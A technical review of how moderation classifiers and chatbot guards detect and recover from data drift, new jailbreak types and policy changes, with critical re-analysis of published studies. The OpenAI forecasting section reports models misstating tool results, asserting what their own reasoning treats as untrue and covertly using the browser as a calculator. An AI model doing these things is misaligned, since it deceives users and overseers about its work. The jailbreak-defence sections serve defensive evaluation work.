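If every test stream contains a change, a detector that is too sensitive will score well. The tester should therefore also run the system on streams without a change, at the volume it will see in deployment. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) did this with census data, drawing 30 daily batches from the same source as the reference data. The population stability index (PSI), a common measure, sorts values into bins and compares each bin's share of the batch with its share of the reference data. With 50 records per batch, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on about 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than two. Fifty records in ten bins leave about five per bin, so the shares vary a lot by chance. A team that monitors a small language community could easily have batches of that size.

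A detector that raises few false alarms can still miss changes. Another of Singh's detectors, maximum mean discrepancy, raised no alarm on nearly all of the 30 days but also missed almost every change that Singh injected. Singh writes that a stricter threshold, corrected for the number of tests, greatly reduces false alarms, but the published counts are identical with and without the correction.

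Unchanged streams can also be used to set the threshold, but the final score should come from different streams. Oda set each detector's threshold on one group of unchanged streams and tested it on another. DDM had no setting that avoided false alarms, and Page-Hinkley avoided them only at a threshold that missed every change in one family of streams. Oda's own monitor raised no false alarms in 40 runs, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 9 percent per run. The fraud study had too few unchanged examples. The researchers chose the settings on 40 dialogues, only seven of them without a change, and the detector did no better on new dialogues than the study's reference value of 0.5.

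The tester should also include some harmless changes, such as a new topic that the frozen copy handles well, and separately count the alarms they cause. These alarms correctly detect a change in the data but may still lead to a pointless update. In Oda's experiment, retraining after a harmless input shift used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. After one kind of concept shift, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862.

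The simplest way to penalise needless alarms is to deduct the labels used to investigate them from the total the system may use to adapt. Suppose that total is 2,000 labels and reviewers need 400 to investigate an alarm. If a detector raises five needless alarms before the new code word appears, no labels are left for adapting to the real change. The tester can also run a second system that has the same number of labels but no detector, and retrains on a fixed schedule. If the second system does just as well, the detector isn't worth using.

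## Measuring whether the system recovers, and at what cost

Once a team knows something has changed, it can move the threshold, rewrite the policy, show the system a few examples or retrain part of the model. The tester has to measure how much of the lost performance each response restores, how long it takes, how many labels it uses and what it breaks elsewhere.

### The protocol

1. Score the system on ordinary posts before the change.
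2. Introduce the change and score the same system, still frozen, on the shifted posts.
3. Make a separate copy of the system for each response the team could really use, and let each copy learn only from the adaptation pool.
4. Score every copy on the same shifted posts, then again on the ordinary posts from step 1.

Choosing a threshold counts as learning, so the posts used to choose it belong in the pool too. *BraveGuard* (2026), which trains a guard for AI agents that operate computers, follows a strict version of this rule. Its developers reserve outside benchmarks for the final score and never use them to pick a version of the model, adjust prompts or look for hard cases.

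The tester also needs three copies of the system for comparison. The first gets no update. The second gets only a new threshold, because a system that flags more posts will also catch more violations. The tester retrains the third on randomly chosen posts, using as many labels as the main method, to show whether selecting posts carefully helps.

The share of the lost performance that a response brings back is

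recovery = (adapted − shifted) / (original − shifted).

In the code-word example, recall on drug-sale posts fell from 80 percent to 45 percent when the posts used the new words. The other figures in this table are invented.

| Response | Recall, new words | Recovery | False positive rate | Recall, old words | Labels used | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45% | 0% | 1.0% | 80% | 0 | – |
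| New threshold | 59% | 40% | 2.6% | 88% | 200 | 1 |
| Rewritten policy | 66% | 60% | 1.1% | 80% | 100 | 2 |
| Twenty examples in the prompt | 70% | 71% | 1.2% | 80% | 20 | 4 |
| Retraining on random posts | 46% | 3% | 1.0% | 80% | 800 | 12 |
| Retraining on posts found by searching for the new words | 78% | 94% | 1.1% | 72% | 800 | 12 |

Random posts are nearly useless here because 800 of them contain only about one drug sale. Retraining on posts with the new words restores almost all the lost recall but lowers recall on posts with the old words by eight points. If fewer than 40 percent of drug-sale posts use the new words, the rewritten policy catches more drug-sale posts overall than the retrained model. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) gives this kind of forgetting as a reason to train a separate model for each new threat. The existing models then stay unchanged, and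 engineers update only the component that routes each input to a model.

The speed of recovery matters as well as the final score. Suppose sellers publish 500 posts a day with the new words. If the team waits 12 days for the retrained model, the system misses 2,100 more of these posts than it would at its original recall. If the team also rewrites the policy on day 2, the extra misses fall to 1,050. An early partial repair can therefore prevent more harm than the tester would expect from its recovery figure, so the tester should record the score for every day.

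Recovery time should be measured from the first shifted post, because harm begins before an alarm goes off. Google researchers use the term "synthetic gap" for the time between a new attack made with generative AI and the counter-measure. According to Search Engine Journal, they say that SAFE, a system of AI agents that investigates spam networks, shortens investigations, but their paper gives no test results.

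Recovery is a ratio of two differences, so it is less precise than the scores behind it. If each of the three scores comes from a separate set of 200 posts, a recovery of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 22 points. When the change did little damage, the ratio is meaningless. A system that goes from 80 to 79 percent and back to 80 has a recovery of 100 percent, but both movements could be chance. The formula also works for the false positive rate if the change affected it. Otherwise, the tester should report only how far the update moved that rate.

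### DriftGuard: from alarm to update

*DriftGuard*, by Xin and colleagues, tests an update together with the monitors that trigger it. The classifier, a small language model called DistilRoBERTa, labels comments as toxic or non-toxic.

The study covers two changes. In the milder one, the classifier was trained on early comments from Civil Comments, a collection from news sites, and scored on 6,500 comments from 2017. In the larger one, it was trained on 12,000 of Jigsaw's toxic and harmless comments and then applied to DynaHate, which contains posts that people wrote to fool hate-speech classifiers. Xin and colleagues used 3,000 DynaHate posts as the adaptation pool and another 3,000 for scoring.

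Seven monitors compare the new data with a reference sample, and an alarm from any of them starts an update. The table shows in bold the figures that set off an alarm.

| What the monitor tracks | Alarm above | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between old and new text | 0.30 | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Rise in the share of identity attacks | 0.005 | **0.0325** | no data |
| Rise in the average identity-attack score | 0.01 | **0.0313** | no data |
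| Rise in the model's uncertainty | 0.03 | 0.0065 | **0.2188** |
| Rise in the average toxicity score | 0.03 | −0.0007 | **0.1409** |
| Rise in the share of comments flagged | not stated | −0.0011 | **0.1653** |
| Rise in toxic comments missed, as a share of all comments | 0.005 | **0.0123** | **0.1311** |

On Civil Comments, the global monitor, which covers all text, raised no alarm, while the monitors for identity attacks and missed toxicity did. Xin and colleagues conclude that a global monitor can miss a change in one kind of harm. That is plausible, but their global monitor raised no alarm even when they replaced the whole dataset with DynaHate, so its threshold of 0.30 may have been too high. They also report no run on unchanged data, which would show how often the more sensitive monitors raise false alarms. The missed-toxicity monitor also needs correct labels, which would arrive late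 on a platform.

After an alarm, the system retrains on 800 labelled examples chosen for their difficulty:

- 280 toxic comments that the model scores as least toxic
- 200 comments with identity attacks that it is likely to miss
- 200 harmless comments that it scores as most toxic
- 120 comments about which it is most uncertain

DynaHate has no identity scores, so other high-ranking posts filled those 200 places. The retraining uses LoRA, which keeps the original model's weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For comparison, Xin and colleagues also scored the model without an update and after retraining on 800 random examples, half of them toxic. They averaged the results over three runs with different random seeds.

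| | Recall | Accuracy | Toxic and missed, share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Civil Comments** | | | |
| No update | 84.5% | 81.5% | 7.7% |
| Random examples | 85.0% | 82.4% | 5.0% |
| Difficult examples | 87.8% | 83.3% | 6.1% |
| **DynaHate** | | | |
| No update | 71.1% | 55.7% | 15.9% |
| Random examples | 81.7% | 58.6% | 7.9% |
| Difficult examples | 85.2% | 60.1% | 8.1% |

The DynaHate result looks like a full recovery. Xin and colleagues set the threshold to reach at least 85 percent recall on Jigsaw comments, but they do not give the exact figure. If the original recall was exactly 85 percent, recovery is (0.8523 − 0.7107) / (0.85 − 0.7107), or 102 percent.

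### The false positive rate on DynaHate

Xin and colleagues do not report the false positive rate, but their other figures determine it. Let m be the share of all comments that are toxic and missed. It equals the toxic share of the scoring set times the share of toxic comments missed, so

toxic share = m / (1 − recall).

For the model without an update, that is 0.1594 / 0.2893, or 55 percent. Errors that are not missed toxic comments must be false positives, so

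false positive rate = (1 − accuracy − m) / (1 − toxic share).

Without an update, the model wrongly flags (0.4432 − 0.1594) / 0.449, or 63 percent, of harmless posts. After retraining on the difficult examples, it wrongly flags (0.3990 − 0.0813) / 0.4496, or 71 percent, which is too many for any platform to use it. The updated model catches 85 percent of toxic posts, but its accuracy of 60 percent is only five points better than flagging everything. The gain in macro F1 that Xin and colleagues report is also small, at 0.0017, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

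On Civil Comments, the same calculation gives a false positive rate of 21.5 percent before the update and 21.1 percent after it. Recall rose by about three points without extra false positives, so the update was a small but real improvement. However, recall had hardly fallen before the update, so this result provides little evidence about whether the system can recover.

Some of the DynaHate gain may come from the choice of threshold. Xin and colleagues used Jigsaw data to set the threshold for the model that was not updated, but used DynaHate posts to set the thresholds for the two retrained models. They did not test the old model with a threshold tuned on DynaHate, so the contribution of retraining alone is unknown.

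By a rough estimate, at least six of the 14 points of extra recall could have come from flagging more posts. If the old model had also flagged a random fifth of the posts it let through, its false positive rate would have been 71 percent, the same as the retrained model's, and its recall would have been 77 percent. Lowering the threshold should do better than flagging at random, because it first adds the posts the model scored as most suspicious.

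The results for random examples also can't describe the same scoring set as the other two models' results, although the paper says they do. On Civil Comments, the random-example results imply a toxic share of 0.0499 / 0.1499, or 33 percent, compared with 50 percent for the other two models. On DynaHate, they imply 43 percent instead of 55.

The macro F1 scores suggest that the reported share of missed comments is probably the wrong number. With a toxic share of 50 percent, the recall and accuracy reported for random examples on Civil Comments give a macro F1 of 0.824, which matches the published figure. With 33 percent, they give 0.811. If the share of missed comments is wrong, then after updating with random examples, missed toxic comments made up about 7.5 percent of all comments on Civil Comments and 10 percent on DynaHate, both worse than with difficult examples. The paper reports the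 opposite and counts this in favour of random updating.

With that correction, the random update on DynaHate has a recall of 82 percent and a false positive rate of about 70 percent. Updating on difficult examples instead raises recall by 3.5 points and the false positive rate by about one point. This is the fairest comparison in the study, because both models had the same number of training examples and a threshold tuned on shifted posts.

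The update also required more than 800 labels, so a team with only 800 could not repeat this experiment. Somebody has to label all the candidates before the system can pick out the toxic comments with the lowest scores. On DynaHate, that meant labelling 1,500 candidates, and tuning the threshold took another 1,500 labelled posts.

Xin and colleagues did not score the updated models on the older comments, so any loss in performance on those comments is unknown. Their confidence interval of 13 to 15 points for the rise in recall on DynaHate is probably too narrow, because they pooled the predictions from the three seeds before resampling, which seems to count each post three times.

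### Learning from one example of each attack

An AI company that finds a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce what it should refuse) may have only a few examples of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a defence works with so few examples. They put a classifier, Llama Guard 2, in front of three chatbots and tested six types of jailbreak. The defender saw one or more successful examples of each type and then had to block new attempts.

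A single example is not enough to train on, so a language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each type, aimed at different harmful requests. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using them:

- retraining the classifier on them
- putting the most similar ones in the classifier's prompt
- training a simple classifier on numerical representations of the prompts
- writing text patterns that match them
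- adding a reminder of the rules to the user's prompt

After one example of each attack type, retraining cut the success rate of those types more than 240-fold, and text patterns cut it more than 15-fold. Peng and colleagues then tested variants of each type that the defender had not seen, such as the same trick with a different encoding. Retraining still cut the success rate of these variants more than 15-fold, or by 93.6 percent. Text patterns lost much more of their effect, as expected of a method that matches wording.

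Most of the benefit of retraining came from the imitations. Attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time, on average over known types and variants, after retraining on only the original examples, repeated to fill the training set, compared with 1.3 percent after retraining with the full set of imitations.

All five methods also made the chatbots refuse more harmless requests. The increase was smallest for retraining, because Peng and colleagues reset the classifier's threshold afterwards so that it refused as many requests in the training data as before. This is a good way to avoid the problem with the DynaHate result, because if the tester holds one kind of error constant, an improvement in the other can't come just from flagging more.

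Even so, the harmless requests for both training and testing came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues note that the classifier may have partly learned to recognise WildChat. A company whose users write differently could see more wrongful refusals. Testing harmless requests that resemble the attacks, such as a puzzle written in code, would also help.

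The experiment measures how many examples a defence needs, but not how long the repair takes. It assumes somebody can identify successful jailbreaks after the fact. Peng and colleagues point out that quick repair is a poor defence where a single successful jailbreak could do great harm. The models are from 2024, so the ranking of the five methods may have changed.

### Later systems that update themselves

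*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) describes a defence that needs no retraining. The system looks up a few examples of harmful requests with safe answers and puts them in the chatbot's prompt. It chooses examples to suit each request because a fixed set written for other attacks did not work against a new one.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, counted how many updates a guard needs to reach its best detection rate. Their guard is a small GPT-2 model that looks for prompts unlike its training data and learns from each one it finds. They tested ten types of jailbreak, kept 50 prompts of each type for scoring and fed the rest to the guard one at a time. Their guard needed a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard.

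Yang and colleagues scored the guard only on prompts it had already recognised as unusual, which made the task easier. They also updated it only on harmful prompts, so it could have done well by learning to block everything. To check for damage, they tested it on 954 ordinary prompts, 640 of them unsafe. A guard that blocked all 954 would have an F1 of 0.80. One version of their guard, with all its weights retrained, also scored 0.80 and caught every jailbreak. It may have been blocking nearly everything, but F1 alone is not enough to tell, and they do not report a false positive rate. With LoRA, F1 was 0.85 and hardly changed during the updates, so that version had not collapsed in the same way.

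Yang and colleagues also updated one guard on all ten types in turn. It caught every test prompt of each type immediately after learning that type. They take this as evidence that the guard still detects earlier types, but each published score is for the type it had just learned. To measure forgetting, they would have to retest the guard on the first type after the tenth update.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run since April 2026 in a commercial chatbot guard from the security company Sangfor, where two of the researchers work. When Sangfor's staff confirm a new threat, they collect at least 30 examples of it. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples, a second program checks them, and the guard retrains from its base model on all the data kept so far.

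The company set a fixed rule for what happens next, covering both recovery on the new threat and loss on old content. The new version goes live if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has not dropped by more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new data. In all other cases, the new version gets an extra round of training. After two failures, people take over.

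Two of the threats show why recall alone is a poor guide.

| | Recall before | Recall after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Harmful requests framed as role-play | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The old guard missed most gambling requests. On role-play prompts, its recall was already excellent because it blocked almost everything, including two thirds of the harmless prompts. A tester who measured recovery only by recall would therefore have missed the problem with role-play.

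Like *DriftGuard*, this system favours training examples that the current guard gets wrong. When Ming and colleagues trained only on difficult examples, F1 was eight to nine points lower than with their usual mix, which includes some easy ones. Training on all 4,000 examples did about as well as the mix, so for these two threats the main benefit of selecting examples was that training took less computing.

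A typical update takes about 16 hours: two of human work, five to write the examples, three to check them and six to train. The extra round adds eight hours. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without their help. It failed on the other, an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language.

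The 16 hours start when staff confirm the threat, so they exclude the time users spent exploiting it beforehand. Some gaps were found only when a customer, such as a bank, complained. The published scores also seem to come from the same test sets used to decide whether a version was good enough to launch, which would make them slightly too high. Three outside sets of similar jailbreaks provide a better check because the system never trained on them. The final guard's F1 on these sets was between 92 and 97.

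The guard continued to detect older threats. Its F1 on the first of the study's six threats was 96.7 just after the update for that threat and 96.2 after the last update. On a general test set from OpenAI, its score fell from 77.0 to 73.8 after four updates, then recovered to 76.8 after six. Testing on old content only after the last update would have missed this drop.

### Rewriting the policy

Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, describes building a policy-reading labeller for requests to undress or sexualise real people in photos. He explained what he wanted to catch, supplied real requests from X, and had a solid draft after half an hour. He then spent another half hour on difficult cases. Finding examples took him longer than writing the policy.

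Willner is a co-founder of Zentropi, the company that sells this technology, so he has an interest in the result. He writes that the labeller performs well on the examples from X, but that he had not tried it on a second dataset and expected somewhat lower accuracy there. Because the adaptation pool was also the scoring set, the hour is good evidence of how fast someone can produce a working policy but weak evidence of how well it works on new requests. Willner points out that an operator can correct mistakes by editing the policy again, but finding them takes fresh labels.

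Existing datasets are of limited use for this check. *CoPE* (2025), the technical paper on the model behind Zentropi's labellers, explains that most public benchmarks do not disclose the instructions their labellers followed, so the developers built their own test.

Results can be much lower on a second dataset. *AdaGuard* (2026) is a guard that reads rules written by the user. Its larger version was right 88 percent of the time on its own dataset, even with policies of 51 to 100 rules, but only 77 percent of the time on a different collection of rules. The two datasets differ in other ways, so not all of the gap comes from unfamiliar rules.

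A new policy also does nothing if the model doesn't apply it. In the image benchmark by Song and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 correctly changed its answer with the policy in only 1.6 percent of cases. A team should therefore run the same kind of paired test on its own posts before it relies on rewriting the policy.

Policy-reading systems also cost more to run, and that extra cost recurs with every post. When Song and colleagues let Qwen3.5-35B reason before answering, it got 30 percent of those cases right instead of 19, but the time per image rose from 0.12 to 13 seconds. One of the models in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* needed a separate call for each of Bluesky's ten harm labels. A platform that handles millions of posts a day may find it cheaper to retrain a small classifier.

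Some designs reduce how much has to be retrained. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) uses one model to turn each post, including its images, into a written summary, and a second to judge the summary against the policy. After a policy change, engineers retrain only the judging model, which handles only text. A version of the judging model trained without any real rule-breaking examples came within 0.2 percent of the F1 of one trained on the full data. If that holds for a new kind of harm, the team could train the model without waiting for real violations.

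### Relabelling old cases

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that keeps a library of 40,000 labelled posts. For each new post, the system finds the 16 most similar cases, and those that are similar enough vote on the label. When the policy changes, the team adapts the system by relabelling the affected past cases, without changing the models.

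The test used 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, sorted into four levels of risk. A policy revision that added exceptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The posts themselves stayed the same, so this is a pure concept shift. The figures are averages over the four levels.

| | Precision / recall, old policy | Precision / recall, new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 |
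| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
| Library of past cases | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |

The library lost less than two points and the fine-tuned model lost more than ten, but the library had been updated with the new labels, while the fine-tuned model had apparently not been retrained. If a model with 76.6 percent recall is not retrained after a revision that changes a fifth of the labels, its recall should fall to 61 percent plus a few chance hits, which is close to the 65.6 percent the fine-tuned model scored. Lu and colleagues do not report how the fine-tuned model does after retraining on the new labels, so the experiment can't show that a library adapts better than a retrained model does.

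The language model with the policy in its prompt lost only about four points, but it was wrong about half the time under either policy. A small loss after a change doesn't make a system good if it performed poorly to begin with, which is another reason to publish the original score along with the recovery.

Lu and colleagues call their method training-free, but it still needs labels. If the revision affected the same share of the library as of the whole dataset, about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases needed a new label. Reviewing those at 30 seconds each takes 67 hours. If reviewers don't know in advance which cases are affected, they have to reread all 40,000, which takes 333 hours.

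## How well simulated tests predict behaviour after launch

A test before launch is a forecast, which can be checked against what happens later. Hardly any such checks have been published for content detectors. A platform would have to record the recall it expects after a change, then publish the recall it measured once the change had happened. Most of the evidence comes from related problems, such as forecasting a chatbot's behaviour or using language models to simulate customers. Deepfake detectors are the main exception, because researchers have tested them on fakes that people actually shared.

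### OpenAI's forecasts of chatbot behaviour

The best-documented comparison of forecast and outcome is OpenAI's deployment simulation, published in June 2026. It tests a language model's replies and not a content detector, but the method is a replay much like the ones used for moderation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

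1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a language model search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and count the known kinds.
4. After release, count the same kinds in real conversations with the same graders.

The study tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or extremist propaganda, and nine concern conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. It drew on about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts in March 2026, improved the simulation after the model's release, and replaced the forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

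OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a log scale, between forecast and real rates across 60 pairs of behaviour and model. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because GPT-5.4's most common misbehaviour was about 150 times as frequent as its rarest, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate strongly. Against the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.88, while repeating the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, gives 0.87. On the score that Williams and colleagues had registered in advance, the simulation beat the GPT-5.2 rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours and was no better on average.

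The simulation was more useful when the rate of a kind of harmful content changed a lot. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI also had results from its usual set of hard prompts. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases (92 percent), and the hard prompts did so in seven (54 percent). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the recorded failure rate was 0.0 percent for every model and so could not be used to predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead narrows to nine out of ten against seven out of ten.

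Four of the behaviours show how uneven the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

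The forecast for tool results was excellent, whereas assuming no change from last time would have missed a threefold rise. The forecast for the browser trick was 21 times too low, predicting a steep fall in a behaviour that more than tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its present form.

### Unrealistic environment or outdated inputs

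A replay can mispredict real rates because the test environment differs from the real product, or because the inputs date from before the launch. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by rerunning the simulation with GPT-5.4 after its release, using real users' conversations with it. Any remaining difference between the simulated and real rates must come from the environment. The difference between the simulated results on old and new conversations comes from the inputs.

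Most of the largest errors came from the test environment. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the test pipeline generated replies differently from the live one, and say they have since fixed this.

A moderation team can split its own error in the same way. Suppose a replay of last quarter's posts predicts that a new detector will flag 1.0 percent of posts, but after launch it flags 0.6 percent. The team then runs the new posts through the test copy, which flags 0.9 percent. The outdated inputs account for a factor of 1.0 / 0.9, or about 1.1, and the environment for 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, so the team should look for a difference between the test copy and the live system, perhaps in how each resizes images or whether each has access to an account's history. This search is easier than OpenAI's was,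 because a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time, while an ordinary classifier should give the same post the same score in both places. Engineers can therefore compare the scores post by post.

Outdated inputs are probably a bigger problem for a detector than they were for ChatGPT, because drug sellers try to evade detection and most people who chat with a new model aren't trying to get past anything. The simulation also covered only one reply per conversation, so it left out how users responded. Even so, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44 when the researchers used WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT data. They also found that the rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, and concluded that the newest conversations would probably have been a better basis than the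 longer periods they used.

The same graders counted misbehaviour before and after release. If a grader missed half of all cases both times, the forecast would still look accurate. Similarly, a team can correctly forecast how many posts its detector will flag even when the detector's recall is poor.

### Artificial and natural changes

Testing a system with artificial changes leaves open whether it will also cope with natural ones. The classic study of this question, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), tested 204 classifiers built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The artificial changes included noise, blur, simulated fog and tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier. The natural changes came from unmodified images, such as those in a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

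Better classifiers do better on almost any test, so comparing raw scores would have shown little. The study instead measured effective robustness,

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is a classifier's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy after the change, and β is the accuracy after the change that one would expect from its ordinary score. If classifiers that score 90 percent on the ordinary test usually score 80 on the new photos, one that scores 82 has an effective robustness of 2 points.

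Effective robustness on the new photos correlated at 0.24 with robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions, and at −0.05 with robustness to alterations designed to fool a classifier. The first correlation accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural changes, and at best it reduced the loss of accuracy on the new test set from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

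Later work is slightly more encouraging. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some sets of artificial corruptions predict robustness to natural changes much better than others. For instance, robustness to artificial blur is a good predictor of robustness to real blur. Taori and colleagues had also found brightness and blur to be among the more informative corruptions, but training on them did not make classifiers much more robust to new photos. A simulated change may therefore help measure robustness even if training on it does not help. Similarly, extra training on posts written to fool hate-speech classifiers did not improve their performance on dated Reddit posts.

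For moderation, this favours artificial changes that closely resemble the expected one, such as swapping in a new drug name rather than adding random typing errors. A team can check the resemblance by ranking several candidate systems on an injected code word, then ranking them again on a replay of a code word that really spread two years ago. If the two rankings differ greatly, the injected test is a poor basis for choosing between the systems.

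### Deepfake detectors on fakes in circulation

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly manipulated. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. The researchers tested nine freely available detectors, three for each medium, then retrained them on 60 percent of the collection and tested them on the rest. They also tested 22 commercial models.

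| | AUROC on the detectors' original tests | AUROC on the 2024 collection | Best accuracy after retraining | Best commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 69% | 82% |

Several detectors went from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. Chandra and colleagues report average AUROC falls of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images, although the video scores in their table give an average fall of about 41 percent.

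The fall is only partly due to newer fakes. People mostly submitted items they could not judge for themselves, so the collection is harder than a random sample of uploads. The audio results somewhat overstate the performance of the commercial detectors, because the researchers sometimes labelled a clip as fake only when two such detectors agreed.

The retraining results are more relevant to adaptation. For audio, retraining on a few dozen hours of real examples raised AUROC from about 0.5 to about 0.9. For images the gain was small, and one simple detector labelled everything fake. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, retrained that type of detector with better settings and reached 81 percent accuracy, one percentage point below the best commercial model. The original result had understated how well the detector could adapt.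 A tester who retrains a system hurriedly with default settings may also underestimate its ability to adapt.

Later tests on AI-generated video have been just as discouraging. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) ranked six detectors on an existing public benchmark and again on new videos of crisis events from nine sources. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.26, though this figure is very uncertain with six detectors. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5 percent of real videos, seven detectors caught between 2.8 and 7.5 percent of the generated ones on average. Flagging 5 percent of all videos at random would have caught about 5 percent of them. In *Reality Perception Gap* (2026), which imitates the compression videos undergo when reposted, no detector caught more than 15 percent of fakes at a false positive rate of 1 percent.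 Both studies used fakes made for testing, so they show that a good score on one test can carry over badly to another, but they are only indirect evidence of how detectors perform on real uploads.

Shortcuts explain part of the gap. For example, if all the real images in a benchmark are compressed and the fakes are not, a detector can score well by recognising compression. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites an analysis that found compression and resolution shortcuts in GenImage, a benchmark with millions of images. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites work that attributes much of the apparent progress to shortcuts. Anyone who builds a test set for a new format should save the rule-breaking and permitted items in the same way, at the same size and quality.

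### Simulated users beside real people

A simulator can run on a platform's real code even if its simulated users behave unlike any real user of the platform. Four studies from 2026 measured how much language models differ from the people they imitate.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 tasks with an AI service agent. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) ran a similar comparison with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Chen (*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, 2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen had a language model write the customer's next message at chosen points, then compared it with the customer's real message. Huang (*Do Simulated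 Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, 2026) did the same with WildChat conversations in which the assistant had disputed or endorsed a belief of the user's.

| Study | What was measured | Real people | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Tasks the agent completed | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Tasks completed, moderately hard group, US users | 39.0% | 60% |
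| Chen | Messages showing resistance, customers who never paid | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Chen | Messages weighing up the purchase, same customers | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Huang | Users who pushed back after the assistant disagreed | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| Huang | Users who pushed back after the assistant agreed | 8.2% | 27.1% |

Simulated customers are mostly too polite, too forthcoming and too patient. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, only 1 percent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. But simulated users do not always make the agent's task easier. Seshadri and colleagues found that on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of Americans.

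Huang's result is the most useful for moderation because it separates how often users do something from how much that changes when the system acts differently. Real users pushed back 12.3 percentage points more often after a disagreement than after an endorsement. The main simulator, a GPT-6 model called Luna, pushed back equally often in both cases. Claude Opus 5.5 reacted to disagreement, but overall it pushed back more than twice as often as real people. The study has a single author and relied on language models to label the messages, so its exact figures should be treated with some caution.

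A moderation team can run the same comparison on its own logs. For example, 30 percent of real sellers might post again within a day of a removal, and 10 percent when their post stays up, while the simulated shares are 60 and 55 percent. The simulated sellers post far too often, but removal raises their share by only 5 percentage points instead of 20. A test with these sellers would be of very little use for predicting how real ones react to a stricter detector.

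Rewriting the simulator's instructions has not solved the problem. Chen told the simulated customers that they were free to lose interest, which cut the average error to a fifth but hardly improved the contrast between buyers and non-buyers, because the simulated buyers became too reluctant. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings, which made some habits more human but lowered the overall index of human likeness from 70.9 to 64.6. Showing Luna real replies from similar conversations did not make it more sensitive to disagreement either.

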